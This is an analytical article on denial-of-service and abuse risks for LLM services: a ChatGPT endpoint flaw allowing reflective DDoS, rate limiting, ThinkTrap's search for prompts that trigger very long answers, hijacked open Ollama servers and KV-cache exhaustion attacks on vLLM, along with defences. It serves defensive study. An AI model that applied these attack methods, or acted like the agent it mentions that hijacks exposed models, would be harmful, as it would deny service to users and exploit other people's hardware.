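A commenter on Hacker News objected that a week is a short wait for a large company. *TRA-2025-12* (2025), by the security company Tenable, supports this view. Tenable sent OpenAI a full report of another flaw on 30 December 2024 and received an acknowledgement two weeks later, on 13 January, after sending a reminder. CyberInsider's *Flaw in ChatGPT API allows powerful reflective DDoS attacks* describes "weeks of attempts" by Flesch, which doesn't match his own account. OpenAI's staff may not have seen the report he sent through BugCrowd. Flesch says BugCrowd's staff asked for videos and screenshots and refused to forward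 it.

OpenAI acted after the flaw drew attention on Hacker News and in the press. BeyondMachines' *Flaw in ChatGPT API enables reflective DDoS attacks* (2025) dates a comment about the fix to 21 January, eleven days after the advisory. CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* reports an update from Flesch that OpenAI had disabled the endpoint and that his demonstration no longer worked. OpenAI did not announce the change, and it did not answer questions from The Register or from CSO Online, which published *ChatGPT API flaws could allow DDoS, prompt injection attacks*.

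The evidence that this route closed is fairly good, because Flesch had a working test and a reason to report it if the test still succeeded. But switching off an endpoint doesn't limit the crawler behind it, and another ChatGPT feature might use the same crawler. OpenAI's 2026 crawler documentation states no maximum number of requests per site, but OpenAI publishes the crawler's network addresses, so website owners can set their own limit. They have less control through robots.txt. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed wording that said this crawler would follow the file. OpenAI now explains that the rules may not apply because a user starts each visit.

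Flesch took the shutdown as proof that the behaviour was a flaw, not an intended feature. That is reasonable, though a company may also switch off a working feature because of bad publicity. He rated the severity at 8.6 out of 10. The rating system adds points when the harm falls outside the faulty system, so the same settings would have scored 7.5 if only OpenAI's own servers had been at risk. The flaw never received a CVE number.

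### Why OpenAI's own load gave little warning

In the earlier cases, the operator's server slowed down or crashed, which gave the operator a warning and a reason to act. Here, OpenAI only had to make a few thousand small downloads, spread over many machines. Flesch suspected that the company would hardly notice them and that only Azure's capacity would limit an attack. He also conceded that his tests were too small to show up in Microsoft's monitoring.

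When a flood of traffic hit OpenAI's own services in November 2023, the company responded much faster. OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) records the first public notice at 12:03 and an attempted fix at 12:41. That evening, OpenAI attributed the outages to traffic that resembled a DDoS attack. The comparison is imperfect, since a visible outage is easier to confirm than a stranger's report, but it fits a Hacker News commenter's view that there was little urgency for OpenAI while the victims were other websites.

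The endpoint may also have put OpenAI's servers at risk. Flesch reported in a second advisory, quoted by CSO Online, that the list accepted written instructions in place of links and that a language model answered them. He suggested that a long list of instructions could slow OpenAI's servers. He published no measurement of this, but each entry could have started a run of the model, which normally takes far more computation than fetching a title.

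Counting requests to each destination would have alerted OpenAI to a flood that its total traffic did not reveal. IETF's *Feeding the crawlers* (2026), a set of slides about websites that an experimenter built to attract crawlers, lists about 150.7 million requests from the crawler that collects OpenAI's training data but only 9,274 from the one that fetches pages for ChatGPT users. A single list of 5,000 links to those sites would have equalled more than half of the 9,274, but it would have been barely visible among all of ChatGPT's fetches.

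## Rate limits on commercial APIs and their absence on open Ollama servers

The ChatGPT endpoint that fetched links accepted requests without a login. OpenAI's and Anthropic's paid APIs require an account and measure how much each customer uses. Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer, has no customer accounts for local models and does not measure how much each client uses. This is harmless while only the owner can reach the server, but thousands of Ollama servers are open to the internet.

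### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

OpenAI limits requests and tokens per minute and per day, and for some models it also limits images or minutes of audio. Customers have to stay under every limit at once, so someone allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute can reach the request limit with 20 short requests, even if they have used few tokens. OpenAI also sets a maximum monthly usage for each organisation, and customers can choose lower spending limits.

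Anthropic separates input tokens from output tokens. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives these standard limits for the Claude Fable 5 models in late 2026, with the monthly cap for all of a customer's spending:

| Tier | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | $500 |
| Build | 10,000 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | $1,000 |
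| Scale | 13,000 | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | $200,000 |

For most customers, the token limits matter far more than the request limit. A Start customer who sent 4,000 requests in one minute would average 25 output tokens per request, about one sentence.

Suppose two clients each send 60 requests a minute. The first sends 100-token questions and gets 100-token answers, for a total of 12,000 tokens a minute. The second sends 10,000-token documents and gets back rewritten versions of the same length, for a total of 1.2 million. A limit on requests applies equally to both, although the second uses a hundred times as many tokens. The Start tier's output limit would not affect the first client, but the second would use up a minute's allowance with ten answers.

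The spending cap is monthly. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, a Start customer who used the full output allowance would spend $1 a minute on output and reach the $500 cap in a little over eight hours. Anthropic then refuses further requests until the first day of the next month, unless the customer obtains a higher cap.

OpenAI also limits how fast a customer's traffic can grow. Above a million input tokens a minute, it advises customers to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from one million to ten million tokens a minute takes about an hour and a half. A customer who grows faster can get an error while still below the ordinary limits, so even a large account may not be able to jump straight to its full allowance.

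### How a token bucket works

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with the token bucket algorithm. The "tokens" here are permits, not fragments of text. Each client has an imaginary bucket that refills at a steady rate of r permits per second, up to a maximum of C. Each request removes the number of permits it requires, and if the bucket holds too few, the server refuses the request.

A limit of 60 requests a minute could mean a bucket with room for 60 permits that gains one per second. If each request costs one permit and the client starts with a full bucket, this could happen:

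| Time | Permits available | Requests sent | Accepted | Refused | Permits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 seconds | 15 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 35 seconds | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The server accepts 95 requests in 35 seconds. This is the most the bucket allows, because a client can spend at most C + rT permits (here, 60 + 35) in any period of T seconds.

A simpler method is to count requests and reset the counter every minute. A client could then send 60 requests just before the reset and 60 just after it, for a total of 120 within two seconds. The bucket would accept at most 62 in that time.

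The bucket's capacity determines how large a burst can be. Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request per second, which corresponds to a bucket with room for a single permit. If a program sends two requests at the same instant, the server refuses one, even though the program has used almost none of its 60. A smaller bucket protects the server better from bursts, but it can also block requests from legitimate programs that send them in bursts.

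A program that hits a rate limit should wait before it tries again. OpenAI counts failed requests towards the limit, so a program that keeps resending without a pause can remain blocked.

### Charging for an answer before it exists

The same algorithm can meter text if each text token uses one permit. The server can estimate the length of the input when a request arrives, but the length of the answer is not yet known.

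OpenAI reserves tokens in advance by counting each request as the larger of the maximum answer length the client set and an estimate of the request's tokens based on its character count. With a limit of 150,000 tokens a minute, a client that sets the maximum to 10,000 can send only 15 requests a minute, even if each answer has just 200 tokens. In the 2024 forum thread *Rate limit error Tier 2 Account Rate Limit Issues with gpt-3.5-turbo*, a respondent suspected that a customer had hit the limit this way, by sending many requests at once with a maximum far above the likely answer length.

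Setting the maximum close to the expected length avoids this, but doing so is difficult with models that reason before they answer. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* explains that the maximum covers the hidden reasoning as well as the visible text. A client that allows 300 tokens for a short answer may therefore get no answer, because the model has used them all for reasoning.

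Anthropic instead counts output tokens as the model produces them and ignores the maximum the client set. This count is more accurate, but the limit takes effect later. Suppose a client with an allowance of 100,000 output tokens a minute sends 200 requests at once, and each leads to a 10,000-token answer. The model has produced nothing when the requests arrive, so the output limit doesn't stop the server from accepting all of them, a total of two million output tokens. If the server reserved 10,000 tokens per request, it would accept only ten requests. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it interrupts answers in progress once a client exceeds the limit.

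OpenAI's formula can miss up to half of a request's tokens because it takes the larger number instead of the sum. It would also reserve almost nothing for a short prompt without a stated maximum, unless OpenAI assumes a maximum or corrects the count afterwards. A server could avoid both problems by reserving the estimated input plus a maximum answer length for every request, then releasing whatever the answer did not use.

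### ThinkTrap and the limit of ten requests a minute

In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage a client can do to a language-model server while sending only ten requests a minute. They chose this rate because they took it to be the usual limit on commercial services. Anthropic's Start tier now allows 4,000 requests a minute for Claude Fable 5, though it also limits tokens.

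ThinkTrap searches for short prompts that lead to extremely long answers. Like the search that found slow texts for Azure Translator, it needs no access to the model's internals, but it scores each attempt by the length of the answer rather than the response time. Testing changes to every part of a prompt would take too many attempts, so ThinkTrap represents each prompt by a short list of numbers. It expands the list with a fixed random formula and picks the closest matching tokens from a public model's vocabulary. It then sends the text to the service, keeps the lists that led to the longest answers and tries new ones near them.

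The researchers ran the search on eight models, using prompts of only 20 tokens and cutting off every answer at 4,096 tokens. For four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, the search produced an answer of that length before the model had written 10,000 tokens in total, which cost about 10 cents for Gemini and 2 cents for DeepSeek. The other four models took up to 100,000 tokens.

A rate limit hardly slows such a search, which needs far fewer queries than the one against Azure did. But 10,000 tokens leave room for only two full-length answers, so earlier attempts can't have guided the search much. These models may give long answers to many strange prompts. Still, four other methods usually got shorter answers for the same budget, which suggests that ThinkTrap's way of choosing prompts helps.

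Li and colleagues measured the load only on their university's own servers, so they did not show that ten requests a minute could slow down Gemini or ChatGPT. The first server ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. Each prompt kept it busy for about four minutes, so at ten new prompts a minute, about 40 were in progress at once. Requests then took longer and piled up, and each unfinished answer kept its part of the KV cache. After about 80 prompts, or eight minutes, the server ran out of GPU memory and many requests failed.

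The researchers repeated the test with lower limits on the length of each answer. The middle column gives the most output that ten requests a minute could demand:

| Limit per answer | Highest demand | Effect on the server |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 tokens | 5,461 tokens per second | Ran out of memory |
| 1,024 tokens | 171 tokens per second | Almost as slow as without the lower limit |
| 256 tokens | 43 tokens per second | Clearly slower |
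| 128 tokens | 21 tokens per second | Stable |

Li and colleagues conclude that limiting answer length is a poor defence, since only the impractical limit of 128 tokens worked. But the demand figures suggest that the results in the lower rows reflect this server's low capacity. It struggled at 43 tokens per second, about what ten ordinary questions a minute would demand with answers of 256 tokens. Its graphics cards date from 2018, and its software was a general library for running models, not one designed to serve many users. An output limit of 1,024 tokens might work well on a faster machine.

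The second server is better evidence. It had eight Ascend 910B processors with 64 GB of memory each and ran a 70-billion-parameter model on proper serving software. At ten requests a minute, it collapsed after several tens of prompts, even with a detector that stopped repetitive answers. Switching between requests after a fixed number of tokens kept it running against a single attacker.

The paper's most striking figures, a fall in throughput to 1% and delays 100 times as long, are less certain. The introduction attributes them to 16 processors and five requests a minute, a setup that matches neither server in the experiments.

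ThinkTrap can get around a limit on requests, but not one on output tokens. Ten full-length answers a minute come to 327,680 tokens, whereas the Start tier for Claude Fable 5 would allow only about three such answers a minute. Li and colleagues mention token quotas as a possible defence but did not test a per-client quota, which helps only if it is well below what the server can produce. Limiting how many requests each client can have in progress would also have stopped the pile-up.

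Price is also an obstacle to attacking a commercial service. The researchers list DeepSeek R1 at $2.15 per million output tokens, so ten full-length answers a minute would cost an attacker about $42 an hour. This does not deter someone who uses a free trial or another person's account.

### Who counts as one client

To limit each client's usage, an operator has to define what counts as one client. OpenAI and Anthropic apply their limits to the customer's whole organisation, so all of an organisation's API keys share one allowance, and creating more keys does not increase it.

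If a homework website with 10,000 pupils runs on one OpenAI account, a single pupil can use up the allowance for everyone, so OpenAI advises its customers to set a usage limit for each user. OpenAI also applies limits to individual projects, and Anthropic lets customers divide their allowance among "workspaces". A company with 40,000 input tokens a minute could restrict one workspace to 30,000, leaving at least 10,000 for the others.

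A service without logins has less information for identifying senders. OWASP suggests using the network address or a device fingerprint, a set of technical details that helps to recognise a browser or computer. But a university or mobile network may send thousands of people's requests from one address, and they would all share one limit. An attacker can also use many addresses to avoid the limit, which would have weakened a per-sender limit on the ChatGPT endpoint too.

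An attacker can also use fake accounts to exhaust a server without exceeding any account's rate limit. If a server can produce 300,000 tokens a minute and each account may use 10,000, 30 accounts can take all of its capacity. Cutting the limit to 1,000 means the attacker needs 300 accounts, but it also limits an honest new user to one fairly long answer a minute.

Commercial services ease this trade-off by giving new customers lower limits than established ones. Anthropic may start them in an Evaluation tier, which it describes as part of its protection against fraud. At OpenAI, the limits rise as a customer buys more credit. An attacker then has to spend time or money on each account, but fake accounts can still be useful. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, mentions a market that resells access to American models through accounts registered in bulk.

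People in the same market also use stolen keys to avoid the costs. A thief with a key gets the allowance that the real customer has built up over months, and the customer pays the bill. The spending cap limits the loss, but a Scale customer who has set no lower limit could lose up to $200,000 in a month. Once the thief reaches the cap, the customer's own programs stop working too.

### What Ollama's default settings leave open

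Ollama has no login, but this does little harm by default because it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. An owner who wants to use the model from another device can open the server to the network by changing one setting.

Owners can also expose a server without intending to. Many people run Ollama in Docker, a program that packages software in containers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, explains that Ollama's own example command for Docker makes the server reachable from outside the machine. Blocking the port in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, does not prevent this, because Docker routes the traffic around ufw.

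Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can list and query its models. They can also copy models, create new ones and make the server download more, which uses network capacity and could fill the disk.

According to *How Ollama Handles Parallel Requests* (2025), Ollama does limit its queue to 512 requests, which it takes in order of arrival, and it returns an error for any further request. The same source gives the default number of requests a model handles at once as four or one, depending on available memory. FAUN.dev's *How Many Requests One Model Handles at Once*, apparently written later, gives it as one.

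These limits protect the server's memory, but they apply to all clients together, so one client can fill all 512 places in the queue. If each answer takes a minute, the next person to get a place waits more than eight and a half hours when the model handles one request at a time, and over two hours when it handles four. While the queue stays full, everyone else gets errors, and the owner's requests get no priority.

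### How many Ollama servers are open

The largest count comes from the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in early 2026, reports 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Far fewer were open at any one time. The scans found 36% of the hosts only once, and about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the sightings. Many hosts were on home internet connections, whose addresses often change, so the total may include some machines several times.

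A newer count is much lower. Cornelißen reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, with the most in Germany, China and the United States. The lower count does not show that owners have closed their servers, because Rapid7 scanned on one day and the two projects may have searched differently. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* adds Rapid7's warning that such counts should exclude likely decoys, which researchers set up to attract attackers.

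*Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys saw the amount of AI-related infrastructure open to the internet grow by 63% in nine months. Researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 open AI endpoints, only 2% of which required a login at the HTTP level, according to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026).

### Stolen computing time and who pays for it

Strangers have clearly accessed many of these servers. Rapid7 found signs of outside access in the lists of installed models on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8%. Cornelißen reports that 3,091 servers had models whose names seem to be markers left by scanners, and 1,817 had models downloaded from bare network addresses. Some markers from June were still there in November. The markers prove that someone could give these servers commands, but not that anyone used them to generate text.

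Lenhard, who works for a company that sells fraud detection, ran 14 decoys that looked like open model servers. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests were just for information about the server, such as its models or version. Only about 6% of the addresses, or some 680, sent requests for a model to generate anything.

A smaller group makes money from the access. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, uncovered by Pillar Security, in which criminals hijacked and sold access to more than 30 models. HackingPassion reports that they sold it at a discount of 40% to 60% and that Pillar counted 35,000 attack sessions in December and January. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, October 2026) describes an AI agent that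 takes over open models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

HackingPassion says the computing power on sale comes from hijacked servers, such as those in people's homes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the marketplace also offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models, which nobody can download and run on a home computer. The sellers would need stolen keys or fake accounts to provide those, or they could pass off a small model as a famous one. Rapid7 found 1,190 Ollama servers that listed models under names such as "gpt-4o" and "claude-3-opus", which were probably small models that someone had renamed.

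SentinelLABS points out that the owner of a hijacked server pays for the electricity and the hardware. A graphics card in a home computer that draws 350 watts around the clock uses about 250 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs a modest $75 at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. A GPU rented by the hour costs the same whether or not strangers use it, so the server's owner mainly loses speed.

Much larger bills are possible if the server can pass requests to a paid service. On 79% of the open servers, Rapid7 found at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner has signed the server in to an Ollama account, a stranger could use up the paid subscription without a password. Nobody knows how often this happens. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it couldn't tell which servers were signed in, and Ransomfeed says it found no case of successful abuse.

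### Closing an open server

The simplest fix is to keep Ollama's default, which accepts connections only from the same computer. In Docker, the owner has to restrict the published port to the local machine explicitly. Those who need access from elsewhere can use a private network or a reverse proxy that requires a login. The example configuration for the nginx proxy in Ollama's documentation only forwards requests and doesn't require a login, so copying it unchanged leaves the server open.

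A login keeps strangers out but does not stop one user from filling the queue, so the proxy also needs a per-user limit, either on tokens or on requests with a maximum answer length. Owners who run only local models can also switch off Ollama's cloud functions, which removes the risk to a paid subscription.

If the list contains models that nobody in the household or company installed, Cornelißen recommends disconnecting the server, saving the logs, replacing every password and key stored on it, and setting it up from scratch, because deleting the models is not enough.

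## One client filling the shared memory of a vLLM server

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that one client's requests can keep other users of a vLLM server waiting for minutes once the KV cache is full. While the GPU has memory to spare, long answers cause less trouble because vLLM works on many requests at once. When an Ollama server handles one request at a time, a long answer holds up everyone behind it.

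### Why long answers alone barely delay other users

In their first test, the researchers ran Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, on one NVIDIA L40S graphics card with 48 GB of memory. vLLM processed 16 requests at once, half to three quarters of them from LoopLLM, an earlier attack that produces long answers by getting the model to repeat itself. Normal users' requests took only 3% to 5.7% longer, and their time to first token hardly changed. The paper also gives the increase as 7 to 8 seconds, which would be 14%, but the figures are consistent if the researchers rounded, say, 7.3 and 7.7 seconds to whole numbers.

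Continuous batching explains the small effect. An older server would start a group of 16 requests together and wait for the last one to finish before starting the next group. Qwen3-8B normally took about 35 milliseconds per token on this card, so an 8,000-token answer takes 280 seconds. A 100-token answer in the same group would be ready after 3.5 seconds, but its place would stay empty for more than four minutes. With continuous batching, another request takes that place at the next generation step. The long answer occupies one place for longer and doesn't affect the other 15.

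vLLM can also split up long prompts. It reads a few hundred tokens, lets the other requests produce their next token, and then reads some more, so a long document doesn't freeze everyone else's answer.

Wang and colleagues did find one way a long answer slows other requests. At every step, the GPU has to read the model's weights and the KV cache of all running requests from its memory. The L40S reads at most 864 GB per second, so reading the roughly 16 GB of weights takes 19 milliseconds. If the requests also hold 20 GB of KV cache, reading it adds 23 milliseconds, and everyone's text appears at about half the speed.

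### What happens when the KV cache is full

vLLM divides the KV cache into small blocks and gives a request more of them as its text grows. The request keeps its blocks until it finishes, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Enough long answers can therefore use up every block, even if the GPU still has computing power to spare.

vLLM then stops admitting new requests. It takes waiting requests in order of arrival, and if the first one doesn't fit into the free memory, it doesn't check the ones behind it. Suppose there is room for 1,000 tokens and the first request contains a 3,000-token document. The 50-token questions behind it would fit, but they have to wait too. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking. The strict order prevents a steady stream of short questions from keeping the document waiting forever.

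Running requests also need more blocks as they grow. When none are free, vLLM pauses the request it admitted most recently and gives its memory to the others. The user sees the answer stop mid-sentence. Pausing the newest request can favour an attacker, because the attacker's earlier requests keep their memory while a normal user's newer request loses its memory. The paused request goes to the front of the queue, and new arrivals wait behind it.

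Before a paused request can continue, it needs its part of the KV cache back. V0, vLLM's older engine, could move the data to the computer's ordinary memory and back. For an 8,000-token request on Qwen3-8B, that is about 1.2 GB, which takes roughly 50 milliseconds to copy each way at 25 GB per second. The newer engine, V1, discards the data and runs the prompt and the unfinished answer through the model again, which takes 0.8 seconds at 10,000 tokens per second. A single pause adds little to the 280 seconds it took to generate the text. But while memory stays scarce, vLLM may soon pause the same request again and have to repeat all of that work.

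### The measured slowdowns

Wang and colleagues designed an attack, Fill and Squeeze, meant to keep the cache full. They tested it on vLLM 0.11.2 with three models. One version used natural-sounding prompts that ask for very long answers, and the other used prompts from ExtendAttack, an earlier attack. The table gives normal users' average time to first token in seconds.

| Model | No attack | Three earlier attacks | Fill and Squeeze, natural prompts | Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts |
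|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 to 1.80 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 0.13 to 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.10 to 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

The paper gives two ranges for the slowdown, 75 to 742 times and 20 to 280 times. The first compares the version with natural prompts to no attack on Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, but leaves out the DeepSeek model, where the slowdown was 68 times. The second range, from the introduction, compares Fill and Squeeze with earlier attacks, but the paper doesn't say which results it used. It can't cover all of them, because the version with natural prompts caused less delay than ExtendAttack alone on the DeepSeek model, and about 750 times as much delay as Engorgio on Gemma3-12B, where Engorgio had no effect. The comparison with no attack is more useful to an operator.

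Waiting times also varied widely between users. On Qwen3-8B, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 400 seconds. These requests alone account for more than a third of the 11-second average, so many other users probably waited much less. On Gemma3-12B, the slowest 1% waited at least 168 seconds, less than twice the average, which suggests that long waits were common. Answers also appeared more slowly once they had started, with the speed on Qwen3-8B falling from about 29 tokens per second to 5.

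These results weaken the paper's claim that earlier attacks are largely ineffective. One of them, LoopLLM, added less than 6% to other users' waits in the first test, but in this one it raised the average time to first token on Qwen3-8B from 0.15 to 1.80 seconds and made vLLM pause requests 1,104 times. A simplified version of the paper's own attack, which only sent requests for long answers, still raised the average to 3.57 seconds. A customer who submits a large batch of long jobs could probably cause similar delays by accident.

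The attack's damage depended heavily on how busy the server was. In a test based on traffic records from a real service, with half of the requests hostile, the time to first token was only 0.14 seconds in the quiet period and 0.21 seconds in the busiest one. When the researchers spread a model over eight GPUs, the attack had little effect until there were more than about 80 normal users. They did not attack any commercial service, but a company let them record memory use on its production servers, where the KV cache was never more than 63% full. The largest slowdowns therefore apply to a small server close to its limit, and later versions of vLLM may behave differently.

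### How much of the cache one client can hold

The size of the KV cache follows from the model's design. For each token, every layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values. Qwen3-8B's published configuration has 36 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, and each number normally takes 2 bytes:

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes per token

The researchers let vLLM use 90% of the card's 48 GB, or 43.2 GB. The model's 8.2 billion parameters take 16.4 GB at 2 bytes each. If vLLM needs another 1.8 GB as working memory, 25 GB remain for the KV cache:

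25,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 147,456 bytes per token ≈ 170,000 tokens

A client with 16 requests of 8,000 tokens each holds 128,000 tokens (18.9 GB), or 75% of the cache. The other 42,000 tokens are enough for 84 conversations of 500 tokens, so this client slows text generation for everyone but doesn't yet block the queue. With 22 such requests, the cache would overflow. The client reaches 75% only when all 16 answers are near their full length. If the requests are at different stages and average 4,000 tokens, the share is about 38%.

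This arithmetic may explain the small effect in the first test. At most 12 of the 16 requests were hostile. If each grew to 8,000 tokens, together they held 96,000 tokens, or 56% of the cache, so the memory probably never filled. They would have needed about 14,000 tokens each to fill it.

Eight GPUs helped because the model's weights take up space only once, leaving room for about 2.1 million tokens across all eight. The same client would take up 6% of that. But an operator who buys eight GPUs for protection has to leave much of their memory unused, and Wang and colleagues consider that too expensive to be a general defence.

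### Capping each client's tokens in progress

A rate limit doesn't control how much memory a client holds, and in the ThinkTrap tests ten requests a minute were enough to exhaust a server. A concurrency limit comes closer, but one that counts only requests doesn't account for their length. In the example, a limit of 16 requests would let a client take up 5% of the cache with 500-token requests or 75% with 8,000-token requests.

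A better limit caps the total tokens in each client's requests in progress. The server or a reverse proxy adds up the prompt lengths and maximum answer lengths of those requests, and makes a new request wait if it would push the total over the cap. The table shows what different caps would do on the example server.

| Cap per client | Largest share of the cache | 8,000-token requests at once | Accounts needed to fill the cache |
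|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 21 | 1 |
| 50,000 tokens | 29% | 6 | 4 |
| 20,000 tokens | 12% | 2 | 9 |
| 8,000 tokens | 5% | 1 | 22 |

With a cap of 20,000 tokens, the client from the example could run only two of its 16 requests at a time. The other 14 must wait in a separate queue for that client. In vLLM's shared queue, they could block every request behind them, which the cap is meant to prevent.

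The cap also restricts honest users. Nobody could submit a 50,000-token report under a 20,000-token cap, so an operator would need higher caps for customers who work with long documents. As with OpenAI's token limits, a user who sets a high maximum output length ties up more allowance than a short answer needs. The cap also does little against someone with many accounts, which Wang and colleagues assume an attacker can get.

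Reserving memory for answers in advance can let one client block others if all clients share the same budget. SGLang, another widely used model server, reserves up to 4,096 tokens for each answer before admitting the request. On a server with room for 170,000 tokens, 42 requests that each reserved the full 4,096 would use up the budget, even if they had barely started and most of the memory was empty. This may be why the three earlier attacks, which caused average waits of at most 10.55 seconds for Gemma3-12B on vLLM, caused waits of 175 to 267 seconds on SGLang. A cap per client avoids this problem because an unused reservation holds back only the client that made it.

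Operators can also lower the maximum answer length, so that each request holds less memory. Wang and colleagues present Llama-3.1-8B as evidence that this works. Their attack did not lengthen other users' wait for a first token on that model, although each further token took 54 milliseconds instead of 32 and vLLM paused requests 27 times. They attribute the model's resistance to a limit of 8,192 tokens for prompt and answer together and to its tendency to stop early. The second explanation is more convincing, because the limit would still allow the 8,000-token answers in the example. Meta also designed the model for 128,000 tokens, so the lower limit probably came from the test's settings. Wang and colleagues object that strict limits rule out some long tasks, but an operator can raise the limit for particular customers.

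They did not test a cap on each client's tokens. The closest result comes from PD3F, a defence in the survey by Gu and colleagues, which schedules requests by their likely resource use and cuts off excessive answers. In tests on six models, it increased the capacity available under attack by up to 500%. Since PD3F combines two measures, the figure doesn't show how much a cap alone would achieve.

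### Fair queuing with the Virtual Token Counter

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the Virtual Token Counter, a fair queuing method that records how much service each client has received. When there is room for another request, the scheduler picks one from the client with the lowest count. The survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) notes that the method also accounts for the difference in compute between input and output tokens.

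If an input token counts as 1 and an output token as 2, a client that has received 40,000 output tokens has a count of at least 80,000. A client that has sent one 300-token question and received a 150-token answer has a count of 600, so its next request goes first. The counter rises with every token the model produces, so the server doesn't have to predict the length of an answer.

A client that has been away for hours would return with a very low count and could then keep everyone else waiting. To prevent this, the scheduler raises a returning client's count to make up for the quiet period.

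Suppose 40 hostile requests at different stages fill the cache, and the same client has another 100 in the queue. If each takes 280 seconds, one finishes every 7 seconds on average. With vLLM's normal order, a new user waits for all 100 to enter, which takes almost 12 minutes. With the counter, the new user is first in line and can enter after about 7 seconds.

But the counter is only used to choose among waiting requests, and it doesn't free memory held by those already running. If the hostile client fills the cache at night, when nobody else is waiting, the first users in the morning still have to wait for one of its answers to finish. If all the answers started together, that could take more than four minutes.

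Tokens are also an imperfect measure of memory use. *Equinox* (2025) criticises the Virtual Token Counter because equal numbers of tokens can use very different amounts of resources. For example, one 8,000-token answer and eighty 100-token answers add the same amount to the count. At 35 milliseconds per token, the long answer holds an average of 4,000 tokens in the cache for 280 seconds. Each short answer holds an average of 50 tokens for 3.5 seconds:

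Long answer: 4,000 × 280 = 1,120,000 token-seconds

Short answers: 80 × 50 × 3.5 = 14,000 token-seconds

The long answer occupies 80 times as much memory over time, not counting the prompts. A scheduler that counted token-seconds against each client would account for this difference. *Equinox* proposes two counters, one for fairness to users and one for resource use.

Wang and colleagues expect fair queuing to remove the main cause of the long waits for a first token, though they did not test it. They also warn that an attacker could split a large request into thousands of short ones to get priority. This works against a scheduler that favours short requests, but the Virtual Token Counter adds up all of a client's tokens, so the attacker would also have to spread the requests over many accounts.

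They suggest two other changes to the scheduler, also untested. The scheduler could let smaller requests pass one that doesn't fit, perhaps with a time limit so that long documents are eventually processed. When memory runs out, it could also pause the request that uses the most memory instead of the newest one. That might pause an honest user's long document, so comparing the total memory each client holds would be safer. In the example, the hostile client has 128,000 tokens in 16 requests, none of which is unusually large.

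### A global cap on untrusted work

A global cap limits all untrusted clients together, so an attacker can't get around it by creating more accounts. The best measurements come from *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a very different kind of system. It was an image service like the one described earlier, in which a small model on each device sends low-confidence pictures to a larger model in the cloud.

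Their defence, Bounded Escalation, gives each client a token bucket, reserves part of the queue for logged-in users, and serves them first. It can also cap total requests from everyone else. In the main test, an attacker spread requests over 250 identities. The table gives the 99th-percentile wait for normal requests and the share of legitimate anonymous requests that the system refused.

| Defence | All normal users | Logged-in users | Anonymous requests refused |
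|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Priority for logged-in users only | 5,262 ms | 77 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without the global cap | 1,600 ms | 77 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with the global cap | 85 ms | 72 ms | 52.1% |

The survey's summary of this test, mentioned earlier, uses starting values from different rows. The wait of 1.7 seconds is from the first row, which had no defence, and the refusal rate of 2.8% is from the third, which had the same defence without the cap. Refusals rose from 0.8% compared with no defence, and the wait fell from 1.6 seconds compared with the defence without the cap.

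The system refused about half of the legitimate requests because its cap could not distinguish them from the attacker's. Normal anonymous users sent about 6 requests per second to the cloud, and the attacker sent 25. The cap admitted about 15 of these 31, or 48%, and refused roughly the same share of both. If the attacker sent 50 per second, the cap would admit only 27% of the total, and normal anonymous users would lose nearly three quarters of their requests.

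In a second set of simulations, a global cap alone worked almost as well as the complete defence. The slowest 1% of normal requests waited at least 94 milliseconds, compared with 87 for the complete defence, and refusals were nearly identical. The other measures became useful when Gu and colleagues raised the cap from 15 to 32 requests per second. Only 1% to 3% of legitimate anonymous requests were then refused, but the slowest logged-in users waited 1.6 seconds with the cap alone, compared with 76 milliseconds with the complete defence. An operator who mainly wants to protect paying customers may therefore benefit more from prioritising their requests than from a strict cap.

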